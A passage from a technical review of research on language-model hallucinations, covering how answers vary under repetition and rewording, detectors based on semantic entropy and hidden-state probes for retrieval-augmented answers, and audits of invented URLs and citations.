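The results for Reddit Answers and ChatGPT may both be right. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues compared websites instead of individual pages, and Jiang and colleagues found that ChatGPT often retrieves a different page from the same site. ChatGPT may also use pages it doesn't cite, or sample more randomly than Reddit Answers does. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to run the model repeatedly on identical retrieved text, which outsiders cannot do with the public versions of these products.

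Across the three products in *Ask Again*, two answers to the same prompt had different first items 32 percent of the time. This variation can make it hard to identify a system's most common answer, true or false. When the two most frequent first items were within 10 percentage points of each other, eight runs were enough to identify the more frequent one only about half the time, and 25 runs were enough 60 percent of the time.

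Other answers hardly varied. When asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini named Kambala first in every run, while Perplexity never mentioned it and listed the same three other sports all 100 times. The prompt was only for examples, so all of these answers could be correct. But a question with one right answer could produce the same pattern, and Busch-Geertsema and colleagues note that a stable answer can be wrong.

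### Changes in wording

People who ask a question again seldom use exactly the same words, and new wording can change both the pages retrieved and the way a model answers from them. In *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026), Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi study *prompt multiplicity*, which occurs when different versions of a prompt achieve similar overall accuracy but produce different answers to individual questions. They measure it in two ways:

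- Ambiguity is the share of questions in a test for which at least two versions of the prompt produce different answers.
- Self-consistency is the probability that two randomly chosen versions produce the same answer to one question.

If nine of ten versions produce one answer and the tenth produces another, self-consistency is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Ganesh and colleagues treat scores of 0.8 or more as stable, so this answer would count as stable. The question would still add to the test's ambiguity, because one different answer is enough to make a question ambiguous. Trying more versions can increase the number of ambiguous questions but can't reduce it. Ambiguity therefore measures how many answers can change, which doesn't tell us how often a user would see them change.

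The researchers tested 16 open-weight models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The newest was Llama 3 8B, released in 2024, so all were much older and probably far smaller than the leading models of late 2026. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, ambiguity (the share of answers that changed in at least one prompt version) ranged from 31 to 70 percent and exceeded 50 percent for ten models. Llama 2 13B Chat averaged 34.8 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.4 points between prompt versions, yet its ambiguity was 60.5 percent. Llama 3 8B Instruct was about as accurate, at 34.6 percent, but its ambiguity was 31.0 percent.

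The Med-HALT prompts differed only in the order of the multiple-choice options, so this result does not measure the effect of wording. Wiki-FACTOR, a test based on Wikipedia, is a better guide because the researchers used software to write ten paraphrases of each prompt. Ambiguity on this test ranged from 37 to 48 percent. But nobody checked that the paraphrases kept the original meaning, so some of the changes in the answers may have been appropriate.

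Some errors persisted through every change. Llama 3 8B Instruct consistently named Rosa Parks as the first person in the US civil rights movement to refuse to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. Claudette Colvin had refused nine months earlier, but Parks's story is far better known. On TruthfulQA, a test of such popular misconceptions, most of the models' errors were stable.

Ganesh and colleagues then added RAG, using BM25 to retrieve passages from a stored copy of Wikipedia. Errors became less common, but many of the remaining errors changed from stable to unstable. On Wiki-FACTOR, paraphrasing changed the retrieved document for 69 to 75 percent of questions with unstable answers, compared with 24 to 29 percent of those with stable correct answers. This supports the researchers' view that inconsistent retrieval makes answers inconsistent. The evidence from FEVER, a test of factual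 claims, is weaker because paraphrasing changed the retrieved document for at least 80 percent of questions, whether their answers were stable or not.

Retrieval sometimes makes answers less consistent by correcting a false one. Without retrieval, Llama 3 8B Instruct mostly stated that a bar owner named Tarracino retired in 1992, with a self-consistency of 0.82. When retrieval was added, some paraphrases of the question brought up a document with the correct year, 1989, and the model gave that year instead. The false date appeared less often, and self-consistency fell to 0.45. In another example, unrelated documents disrupted a correct answer about a boxer who trained with the Croatian national team. A drop in consistency therefore isn't enough to tell whether a falsehood has become more or less frequent.

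Two tests of newer systems suggest that wording still affects models' answers. *AusClinBench* (2026), a benchmark on Australian clinical policy, includes a July 2026 test in which ten models' answers stayed consistent under rewording in 67 to 93 percent of cases, depending on the model. Two identical runs of one model agreed on 97.2 percent of results, which suggests that rewording a question changes more answers than repeating it, though the rewording test had only 15 questions. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) tested 15 questions about bird flu, asked 30 times each in their original form and in five rephrasings. The answers were very similar in meaning overall, but how similar they were depended on the phrasing. The study did not assess accuracy, and answers that are similar in meaning can still differ in a dose or date.

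### Wrong answers that return with search on

To count repeated falsehoods, researchers have to check whether answers are true and whether they agree with each other. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) measured both for GPT-5.3 Instant but reported the results separately. They asked the model 401 multiple-choice questions three times each, through the ChatGPT website and OpenAI's developer interface, with search enabled and disabled. About half the questions came from BBQ, a test of social bias, and the rest from SafetyBench, a test of safety knowledge and judgment.

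Enabling search lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 7.9 percentage points, depending on the test and interface. The share of questions with inconsistent answers rose in three of the four comparisons, including from 14.7 to 21.2 percent for BBQ on the website. It fell only for SafetyBench on the website, from 12.3 to 8.4 percent.

These figures limit how often the same wrong answer could have recurred. With search enabled through the developer interface, 19.4 percent of SafetyBench answers were wrong, and 12.8 percent of questions received inconsistent answers. Even if every answer to the inconsistent questions was wrong, at least 19.4 − 12.8 = 6.6 percent of all questions received the same wrong answer three times. At least one of the three answers to each inconsistent question was wrong, so this share is at most 19.4 − 12.8/3, or about 15.1 percent. The same calculation for the website gives a range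 of 7.2 to 12.8 percent.

Self-consistent errors therefore persist when search is available. But choosing a wrong option differs from inventing a fact, and the model may not have searched for every question, since only 74 percent of SafetyBench answers from the developer interface and 61 percent of those from the website cited a source.

Three runs are also too few to distinguish a wrong answer that appears every time from one that appears in most runs. In October 2025, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues at the search company You.com used 64 runs to test several models on 50 questions that required combining facts from different documents (*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*). GPT-5 with web search answered correctly in 77.3 percent of runs, GPT-4o with search in 63.5 percent and GPT-4o without search in 38.2 percent.

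The study's figures can also be used to estimate how often an error is followed by another error on the same question. Let *e* be the overall error rate and *σ²* the variance of the error rate between questions. Two runs on a randomly chosen question are both wrong with probability e² + σ². Dividing by *e* gives the probability that a second run is wrong when the first one was:

e + σ²/e.

For GPT-5 with search, *e* was 0.227 and *σ²* was 0.088, so the probability that a second run is wrong when the first was wrong is about 61 percent. It is 84 percent for GPT-4o with search and 89 percent without. These figures are upper limits on how often the same wrong answer returned, because two wrong answers can differ. Mustahsan and colleagues also counted runs that timed out as errors. All of these models have since been replaced.

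A false or outdated page doesn't always lead to a wrong answer, even when it is easy to find. In the July test from *AusClinBench*, live search raised the accuracy of all ten models to between 84 and 95 percent. They improved even on questions designed so that the easiest answer to find online was an outdated or foreign rule, where the researchers had expected search to reduce accuracy. In the formula, this would mean *a* was low even where *q* was probably high.

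None of these studies reports how often a particular falsehood returns across runs when a model searches the live web. Yuan and colleagues counted such repeats for invented skill names, but not for statements about the world. To measure how often false statements return, researchers would need to ask one version of a model the same factual questions many times and save every page it retrieved. They would then check each atomic claim and group the false ones that have the same meaning. Comparing runs that did and did not retrieve a page containing the falsehood would give rough estimates of *q*, *a* and *b*. Those runs may also differ in their queries and other pages, so researchers would need to remove that page from some sets of results to find out how much it contributed to the repetition.

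## Detecting errors from repeated answers and internal signals

Asking a model the same question several times can reveal errors even when nobody knows the right answer. If a model gives three different birthplaces for one person, at least two are wrong. The method fails when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. Some researchers therefore look for signs of error in the internal activity of the model that wrote the answer, or of a second model that reads it.

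### Measuring disagreement

In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) tested a way to check GPT-3's writing without a database of facts or access to the model's internal workings. They had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, then drew 20 more versions of each at a temperature of 1.0. They scored each sentence in the original passage by how poorly the 20 versions supported it. In one variant, a language model reads each version and decides whether it supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0 and "no" as 1, so a sentence that 16 of the 20 versions fail to support scores 0.8. Four other variants compare the texts differently, for example with a small model trained to recognize contradictions. SelfCheckGPT detected false sentences better than methods based on GPT-3's token probabilities.

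Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, reduced the disagreement to one number per question. The procedure has three steps:

1. Draw several answers to the question. The main tests used ten, at a temperature of 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one group.
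3. Find the share *p* of the answers in each group, and compute the semantic entropy, −Σ p ln p, over the groups.

This version is the simpler of two and needs only the text of the answers. The other weights each answer by its token probabilities, but the two performed about equally well.

Suppose ten answers to the question of where Claude Shannon was born split into five for Petoskey, three for Detroit and two for Chicago. The semantic entropy is

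−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 = 1.03.

Ten different answers would give an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30, the highest possible value for ten samples. If all ten answers are Detroit, there is one group with *p* = 1, and the entropy is zero because ln 1 = 0. Ten correct answers would also score zero, so the measure can't show whether a consistent answer is right or wrong.

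The grouping can also go wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 70B sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The software put these in separate groups, which made a correct answer look doubtful.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that treats every wording as a different answer. The models had no access to search or documents. The researchers withheld the passages supplied with some questions because the models made too few errors to study when they had them. They claim only to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily from sample to sample, and state that the method does not help when a model is consistently wrong.

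Semantic entropy can also be applied to answers based on retrieved documents. According to *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (2025), using *N* samples requires N + 1 answers from the main model and N(N − 1)/2 comparisons by a second model, or 11 answers and 45 comparisons for ten samples. Every sample uses the same retrieved passages, so the entropy measures variation in how the model answers from those passages, but not variation in what a new search would find.

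*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which compared 16 detectors under the same conditions, found that the method did much worse with documents. The researchers drew five samples per prompt from Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B. On RAGTruth, the collection of document-based tasks that Sun and colleagues used to test ReDeEP, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.61, depending on the model. The variant of SelfCheckGPT that looks for contradictions reached 0.61 to 0.71.

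The length of the answers probably explains part of this. If five long answers each differ in one detail, they form five groups and get the maximum entropy, whether or not any of them contains an error. Farquhar and colleagues avoided this problem in biographies written by GPT-4 by splitting each biography into separate claims, writing questions that each claim would answer, and measuring the entropy for each question.

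### Errors that appear in every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the case that semantic entropy misses. They first recorded a model's answer at a temperature of zero, *r*, and then drew *k* samples at a higher temperature. The answer is a self-consistent error if *r* is wrong and

r₁ ≡ r₂ ≡ … ≡ rₖ ≡ r,

where ≡ means that two answers have the same meaning. They used 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 and called every other error inconsistent.

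Counting only perfect repeats misses some very common errors. A wrong answer that appears in 90 percent of samples will appear in all 15 only 21 percent of the time. The low temperature, however, makes perfect repeats more likely. If an answer depends on a choice between two tokens, with probabilities of 80 and 20 percent at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the chance that all 15 samples give the likelier answer from 3.5 to 40 percent.

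Tan and colleagues counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The models answered science questions from SciQ and trivia questions from TriviaQA without search or documents. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Self-consistent errors, which asking again will not expose, therefore make up a larger share of the errors in larger models. Tan and colleagues did not establish the cause, but they suggest common misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training.

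They then tested detectors on the two kinds of error separately, each time mixing the errors with an equal number of correct answers. The table gives each detector's AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states to predict whether an answer is wrong. The probes in this table were trained on TriviaQA, not SciQ.

| Detector | Evidence it uses | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
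|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Ten sampled answers | 0.882 | 0.461 |
| Token probability | Average log-probability of the answer's tokens | 0.819 | 0.633 |
| Self-rating | Probability the model gives to its answer being true | 0.763 | 0.625 |
| Probe | The model's hidden state | 0.908 | 0.729 |
| Cross-model probe | Hidden states of the model and a second model | 0.939 | 0.829 |

Semantic entropy was among the best detectors of inconsistent errors but slightly worse than guessing on self-consistent ones. This follows from its formula, because a self-consistent error should have an entropy of about zero, which a correct answer can at best match. The pattern was similar for all four models tested, which also included Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 14B and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model. Across the two question sets, semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.36 to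 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

The ordinary probe held up better but also lost accuracy. Self-consistent errors therefore look more like correct answers even inside the model.

### Using a second model

Tan and colleagues used a second model because different models seemed to make different self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5 14B on only 9.6 percent of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error.

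The cross-model probe exploits this difference without drawing any new answers. The second model, which the researchers call the verifier, reads the question and the first model's answer. A separate probe, trained on the verifier's hidden states, then gives its own error score. The final score is a weighted average,

score = (1 − λ) × (score from the first model) + λ × (score from the verifier),

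where the researchers choose the weight λ, between 0 and 1, that works best on a separate set of examples. The verifier improved the detection of self-consistent errors in all 16 comparisons, by 0.015 to 0.100 in AUROC.

Some of the improvement came from using a stronger model. When Qwen2.5 72B checked answers from Qwen2.5 7B, the best weight was λ = 1, so the final score didn't use the 7B model's hidden states at all. But a weaker model also helped. Llama 3.2 3B alone scored slightly lower than Qwen2.5 7B's own probe (0.813 against 0.825), yet combining the two raised the score to 0.845, so Llama must have supplied some information that the probe lacked.

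The 9.6 percent figure is weak evidence that models seldom share errors. It comes from one pair of models, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama may have answered most of those questions correctly. If Llama answered 80 of 100 such questions correctly and gave the same wrong answer as Qwen on 10 of the other 20, the overlap would be only 10 percent. The models would still agree half the time when both were wrong.

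Agreement is much higher in studies that count only the questions both models got wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined multiple-choice questions with three wrong options, where models choosing at random would agree on a third of their shared errors. Agreement was substantially higher than that, and higher still between accurate models and between models from the same developer. Two closely related Llama models chose the same wrong option on 97 percent of their shared errors.

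Voting among models also helps less when they share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a multiple-choice benchmark from October, models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was 84.3 percent accurate, while the best single model reached 90.5 percent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a simple vote did not always select that answer. Part of the shortfall may come from counting weak and strong models equally. Multiple-choice questions also make wrong answers more likely to match, because a model writing its own answer can be wrong in many more ways.

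### Reading activations while a model uses documents

Tan and colleagues' probes test for signs that an answer is false, while detectors for RAG usually test for signs that it did not come from the retrieved documents. ReDeEP did this by comparing the activity of attention heads with that of feed-forward networks. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead traces each statement in an answer back through the model.

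The SIRG system estimates how much each earlier piece of text contributed to each new token. It then totals these contributions for each statement and links the statement to its main sources. Hallucinated statements tended to depend more on what the model had already written and less on the retrieved documents. A small language model reads each statement with its sources and decides whether the statement is hallucinated.

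On RAGTruth's answers from two Llama models, SIRG had F1 scores of 0.77 and 0.82. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of target cases the detector finds, so it can't be compared directly with AUROC. SIRG requires a slow calculation for every token. It also requires the weights of the model that generated the answer, so people who can use that model only through a company's website or API can't use SIRG.

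Access to a model's internals doesn't guarantee better detection. In OpenHalDet's RAGTruth tests, a hidden-state probe similar to Tan and colleagues' scored 0.70 to 0.78, well above semantic entropy. But on answers from Qwen3 14B, the eight detectors that read internal activity averaged 0.64, while the five that used only token probabilities averaged 0.67. One of those five measured how improbable the answer's tokens were and scored 0.74 from a single answer. Methods that draw repeated answers were consistently among the more computationally demanding, and the extra computation did not always improve detection.

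### When the model is closed

When the original model is closed, a detector can use the internal activity of an open model that reads the finished answer. Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026) tested this in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*. They gave the source document, the question and the answer to seven open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. They then trained a classifier on 18 signals, including how strongly each model attended to the source while reading the answer. The best version for each model had an AUROC of 0.814 to 0.837 on RAGTruth. Model size mattered little, since the smallest model reached 0.825.

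Singh and colleagues report a large improvement over ReDeEP, but they compare their results with ReDeEP scores of 0.733 and 0.746. ReDeEP scored 0.82 on answers from Llama 2 13B, and a comparison with that score would nearly eliminate the advantage. The classifier's AUROC also fell to between 0.733 and 0.768 on a collection it had not seen in training. The researchers attribute this drop to training on documents cut to 1,200 characters, when those in the new collection averaged about 3,000.

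Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, have an open model read the same answer twice, once with the retrieved documents and once without. For each token of the answer, they subtract one hidden state from the other:

Δh = h(with documents) − h(without documents).

If the Wikipedia article on Shannon is in the prompt, "Petoskey" should produce a clear, coherent change because the article supports it, while an invented "Detroit" should produce a weaker or less coherent one. The documents may affect a later word only through an earlier part of the answer, so CORTEX also estimates the change that earlier words can explain and subtracts it. A trained classifier uses both measurements to score each token, and a final step smooths the scores so that neighboring tokens tend to get the same label.

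Furumai and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B as readers. On RAGTruth's question-answering section, the AUROC was 0.924 to 0.937 for individual tokens and 0.891 to 0.908 for whole answers. The token scores make the method look better than it would be in use, because few tokens are hallucinated. Average precision, which roughly measures the share of flagged tokens that people had also marked, was only 0.55 to 0.59, so a user would still see many false alarms.

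| System | Access it needs | RAGTruth result |
|---|---|---|
| SIRG | Documents, labeled examples and the original model's weights | F1 of 0.77 and 0.82 on answers from two Llama models |
| Singh and colleagues' proxy analyzers | Documents, labeled examples and any suitable open model | AUROC of 0.814–0.837 on all three tasks together |
| CORTEX | Documents, labeled examples and any suitable open model | AUROC of 0.891–0.908 for whole answers, on question answering only |

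Reading a second model's activations may not be better than having that model compare the texts. Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues (2026), in *SIRIN*, tested both approaches with Qwen3 4B on RAGTruth's three tasks. Probes of its hidden states, which take little compute to run, reached 0.77 to 0.88. The same model reached 0.92 to 0.94 when trained to judge the answer from the text alone. GPT-5.4-mini reached 0.82 to 0.89 without that training.

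A second model also can't be used to measure how uncertain the first one was. Parchiev and colleagues left uncertainty scores out of their RAGTruth comparison for this reason. Manakul and colleagues found in 2023 that LLaMA's token probabilities predicted GPT-3's errors much less accurately than GPT-3's own probabilities did.

A detector trained on one model's errors also may not work on another's. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shen, 2026) scored RAGTruth answers by how closely their sentences resembled the retrieved passages. Hallucinated answers from Llama 2 models scored lower than accurate ones, as expected, but those from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B scored higher. One hallucinated GPT-4 answer, about cleaning under a laptop's keys, got a perfect score because its wording closely followed the passages. The GPT-4 result is based on very few errors, since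 only 4.4 percent of the model's answers contained a hallucination and the test set included only 146 of its answers. Shen's method compares texts and does not use activations, but the other detectors might face the same problem. All the answers in RAGTruth come from these older models, so high scores on it don't show how well a detector would work on the leading models of late 2026.

### When agreement is useful evidence

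Agreement between repeated answers is useful to the extent that correct answers agree more often than wrong ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a model gets 30 percent of questions wrong. If ten samples all agree on 70 percent of the questions it gets right and 10 percent of those it gets wrong, a unanimous answer has about a 6 percent chance of being wrong. If they instead agree on 60 percent of the questions it gets wrong, that chance is about 27 percent, only slightly below the original 30 percent. The same test can therefore work well on one set of questions and fail on another.

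Comparing repeated answers works best when the model has to answer from memory and the question has one short correct answer and many plausible wrong ones, because random errors are then unlikely to coincide. Naser's proposal to use repetition as a filter for real references relies on the same principle. Disagreement is more dependable evidence of error than agreement is of correctness, since incompatible answers to such a question can't all be right. Agreement between models is most informative when they come from different developers and learned from different material.

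Consistency can accompany a higher risk of error. In a medical case study, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that models that applied concepts more consistently across related prompts were more vulnerable to clinician-confirmed mistakes. The link remained after the researchers accounted for the models' benchmark scores. Ganesh and colleagues likewise concluded that existing detection techniques identify consistency rather than correctness.

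When samples share a false page, their errors are not independent, so their agreement is not good evidence that the answer is correct. Suppose a retrieved page gives a false date and the model repeats it in 80 percent of samples. On average, ten samples from the same pages will split eight to two in favor of the false date. The entropy of that split is 0.50, about half that of the 5–3–2 example, so the answer looks fairly safe. A majority vote would also choose the false date.

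*LODESTAR* (2026) measured the entropy of a model's first answer token after the model read different retrieved passages. The average was 1.22 for misleading passages and 1.33 for all the others, so a system that kept the most confident answer would tend to favor the misleading passages. The difference is small, and some of the other passages may have been merely unhelpful, which would leave a model uncertain.

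Running a new search for each sample would help if only some searches returned the false page, but not if the page ranked near the top every time. Adding more models would not help if they all repeated the false claim, as several chatbots did with the invented hot-dog-eating championship. Comparing the answer with its documents would not help either. Furumai and colleagues acknowledge this limit for CORTEX, which detects unsupported content but does not determine whether the documents are true.

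## Checking whether cited sources exist

Software can look up thousands of cited pages and papers without querying the model again or reading its activations, because whether a source exists doesn't depend on which model cited it or how confident the model was. These lookups can find faulty references, but they can also make a real source look invented.

### Looking up a web address

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (April 2026), Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch checked web addresses given by commercial systems that can search the web. Their software requests each address and treats it as dead if the connection fails or the site returns an error code, except code 403, which usually means that the site blocks automated visitors. The software then looks up each dead address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. It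 labels the address stale if the archive ever saved a copy, since the page must once have existed, and hallucinated if not.

The first set of addresses came from DRBench, a benchmark of 100 research tasks in Chinese and English. Other researchers had already collected the answers.

| System | Addresses | Dead | Stale | Classed as hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 4.8% | 3.0% |
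| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 5.2% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 0.8% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 1.1% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 336 | 5.4% | 0% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini with search | 296 | 7.4% | 0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7% | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 0% | 8.8% |
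| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% |

The paper gives a total of 53,090 addresses for DRBench, but the counts for these ten systems add up to only 23,269. The larger figure probably includes systems that Rao and colleagues left out of the analysis. Newer models have since replaced all ten.

The two deep research agents had a combined rate of 10.7 percent of URLs classed as hallucinated, compared with 4.8 percent for the eight search-augmented models. Gemini's agent supplied almost three-quarters of the agents' URLs and accounts for the whole gap. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than any of the four OpenAI models with ordinary search. Rao and colleagues suggest that an agent may combine parts of URLs it has read into new ones, and that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited. They could not test either idea without access to the systems' internal design.

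The second set came from ExpertQA, which has 2,177 questions from specialists in 32 fields. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, all using search, produced 168,021 URLs, of which 8.2 percent were dead. The rate ranged by field from 5.4 percent in business to 11.4 percent in theology. Claude's rate varied the most, from 4.0 percent in mathematics to 17.4 percent in medicine, where GPT-5.1's rate was 7.1 percent and Gemini's was 5.3 percent.

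These differences between fields are in dead addresses, not invented ones. For ExpertQA, the software also took the addresses from the search tools' own records instead of the text of the answers. A search engine may list a page that has since moved, but it is unlikely to list one that never existed. The differences therefore probably reflect how quickly web pages disappear more than how often models invent addresses. The range of 3 to 13 percent for hallucinated addresses comes only from DRBench, although the paper's conclusion applies it to both sets.

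### Is the rate a lower bound?

If the Wayback Machine never saved a real page, the page's address will look invented once the page is gone. Rao and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, but elsewhere in the same paper they wrongly argue that gaps in the archive can have the opposite effect, making an invented address look stale. They also describe their rates of hallucinated addresses as lower bounds, although these gaps can raise the rates.

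The size of this error depends on how much of the web the archive covers. If *D* is the share of addresses that are dead, *S* the share that are stale, and *c* the fraction of vanished pages that the archive had saved, the share of invented addresses is

D − S/c.

If the archive had saved 80 percent of the vanished pages, the rate of invented addresses would fall from 3.5 to about 1.9 percent (10.1 − 6.6/0.8) for OpenAI's agent and from 13.3 to 12.0 percent for Gemini's agent. If the archive had saved only 65 percent, OpenAI's agent might have invented no addresses. The rate for GPT-4.1 would stay at 5.4 percent in either case because none of its dead addresses had an archived copy, though that rate represents only about 18 addresses.

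Other errors make the count too low. Some sites return a success code for pages that don't exist, so an invented address there looks live. Sites that block automated requests may also return code 403 for any address, real or invented. When Rao and colleagues tried 383 of these blocked addresses in a real browser, they judged 99.7 percent not to be dead. But 83.8 percent still led only to a paywall or another barrier, which shows that the site works but not that the page exists. Because errors can make the count too high or too low, the published range is an estimate, not a minimum.

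### Letting models check their own addresses

Rao and colleagues turned the lookup into a small program called urlhealth and let three models use it while answering 435 ExpertQA questions. The models could check their URLs and replace bad ones before giving a final answer.

| Model | Dead addresses without urlhealth | Dead addresses with urlhealth | Addresses it could not classify |
|---|---|---|---|
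| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

The improvement is large, but the final rates are probably too low. They leave out addresses that urlhealth could not classify, usually because a site blocked it or limited its requests. In a browser check of 600 such addresses from the earlier ExpertQA answers, 11 percent were dead. At that rate, about 2 percent of all addresses from GPT-5.1 and Claude would be dead but uncounted.

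The figure for GPT-5.1 is also uncertain because a fuller breakdown in the paper gives a different total. It lists 2.4 percent of the model's addresses as faulty, with 0.6 percent stale and 1.8 percent probably invented. The breakdown covers every address the model proposed, so it may include some that the model later dropped, but the paper does not explain the difference.

A weaker model, GPT-5 nano, ran checks with the same tool, urlhealth, but kept proposing addresses that the tool had flagged, and 7.5 percent of the addresses in its final answers were not live. Forty-eight invented addresses persisted, some through as many as 14 rounds of correction.

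### Looking up a scholarly reference

A scholarly reference is harder to look up because the software first has to work out which words are the title, the authors and the year. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, describes a careful procedure:

1. Extract the title, the authors and any identifier, such as a DOI, a permanent code that a publisher registers for a paper.
2. Look up the identifier and compare the title registered under it with the cited title.
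3. If that does not confirm the reference, search for it in Crossref and OpenAlex, two large databases of publications.
4. Score the similarity of the titles. A score of at least 85 percent is a match, and a score from 50 to 85 percent is a partial match.
5. Compare the authors of the unresolved references with those of the closest records, then have a person review them.

İlter records a reference as "not found" only if every search ran successfully. If a database didn't respond, İlter records the reference as "not checked" unless another lookup resolves it.

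The similarity score uses the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one title into the other. A common version of the score is 1 minus this distance divided by the length of the longer title. *GhostCite* requires a similarity of 0.9 and gives an example of a real paper that fails. The reference cites the paper as "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR", which has 42 characters, but the full title has 150. The distance is therefore at least 108, so the similarity cannot exceed 1 − 108/150, or 0.28. The researchers found the paper by hand, and its authors and venue matched the reference.

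Preprints cause similar problems because authors often change a title before publication. The lookup service of arXiv, a large preprint server, returns only a paper's latest title, so İlter also compares the cited title with that of the first version. Translation can also cause mismatches. The machine learning conference ICLR (2026) used a checker that flagged real papers when authors had translated their non-English titles into English.

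A wrong year matters most when the software combines several details into one score. Naser's audit used such a score, and 8 of 75 references counted as hallucinated turned out to be real. If a reference has the right authors but the wrong year, and omits one of the title's ten different words, it gets 54 of 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and none for the year. Its total of 74 is below the 80 needed for a confirmed match.

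Wrong years are common even when models can search the web. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, with search on, on the bibliographic details of 931 real papers. The year was correct in 88.3 percent of all entries, but in only 67.0 percent of entries for papers from 2025 and 2026. Every detail was correct in 50.9 percent of entries, so a checker that required perfection would have rejected almost half of them. Only 1.8 percent of the details were fabricated, and most of the other errors were omissions or partial matches.

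Rao and Callison-Burch accept preprint details as correct even if the paper later appeared in a journal or at a conference. But their records listed an arXiv version for only 5 of the 247 AI papers they first collected, although AI researchers routinely post preprints there. They also counted "arXiv preprint" as the wrong venue for a paper presented at a major conference. Some of the errors they report may therefore be legitimate citations of preprints.

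A missing record in one database is weak evidence that a work doesn't exist. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) gave GPT-5.1 up to five database lookups per reference and asked it to identify the faulty ones. The lookups raised the share of faulty references it caught from 83.7 to 96.7 percent, but also raised the share of valid references it flagged from 41.1 to 47.8 percent. The model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database returned no match. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference automatically only if it is missing from several databases or its details conflict with a record.

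### How 17 percent became 0.14 percent

In January 2026 İlter reported that 17.0 percent of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models did not lead to any publication. In November, after a reader questioned the figures, İlter replaced the paper with a re-audit that put the rate of fabricated references at 0.14 percent.

The first audit read the references from PDF files. Extracting text from a PDF can remove spaces, so a DOI sometimes ran into the web address after it. The search pattern allowed letters, colons and slashes, so the software treated the combined string as one long DOI. When the lookup failed, the software recorded the identifier as hallucinated. Of the 154 citations in this category, 116 had extra text attached and 33 had been cut short. Missing spaces also prevented titles from matching, and the software wrongly extracted pieces of tables and captions as references.

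For the re-audit, İlter used the source files for the papers' PDFs. None of the 939 citations that the first audit had flagged was a fabrication. Of these, 731 corresponded to actual references, 652 of which were confirmed by automatic lookup, and the other 208 corresponded to no reference. Churilov's recheck of invented package names against live registries led to a much smaller correction, lowering every model's rate by about a fifth.

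The re-audit found 13 fabricated references among the 9,012 it could check. Nine of the 13 were in papers from which the first audit had extracted no citations. The first audit had missed all 13, and all of its flags were wrong.

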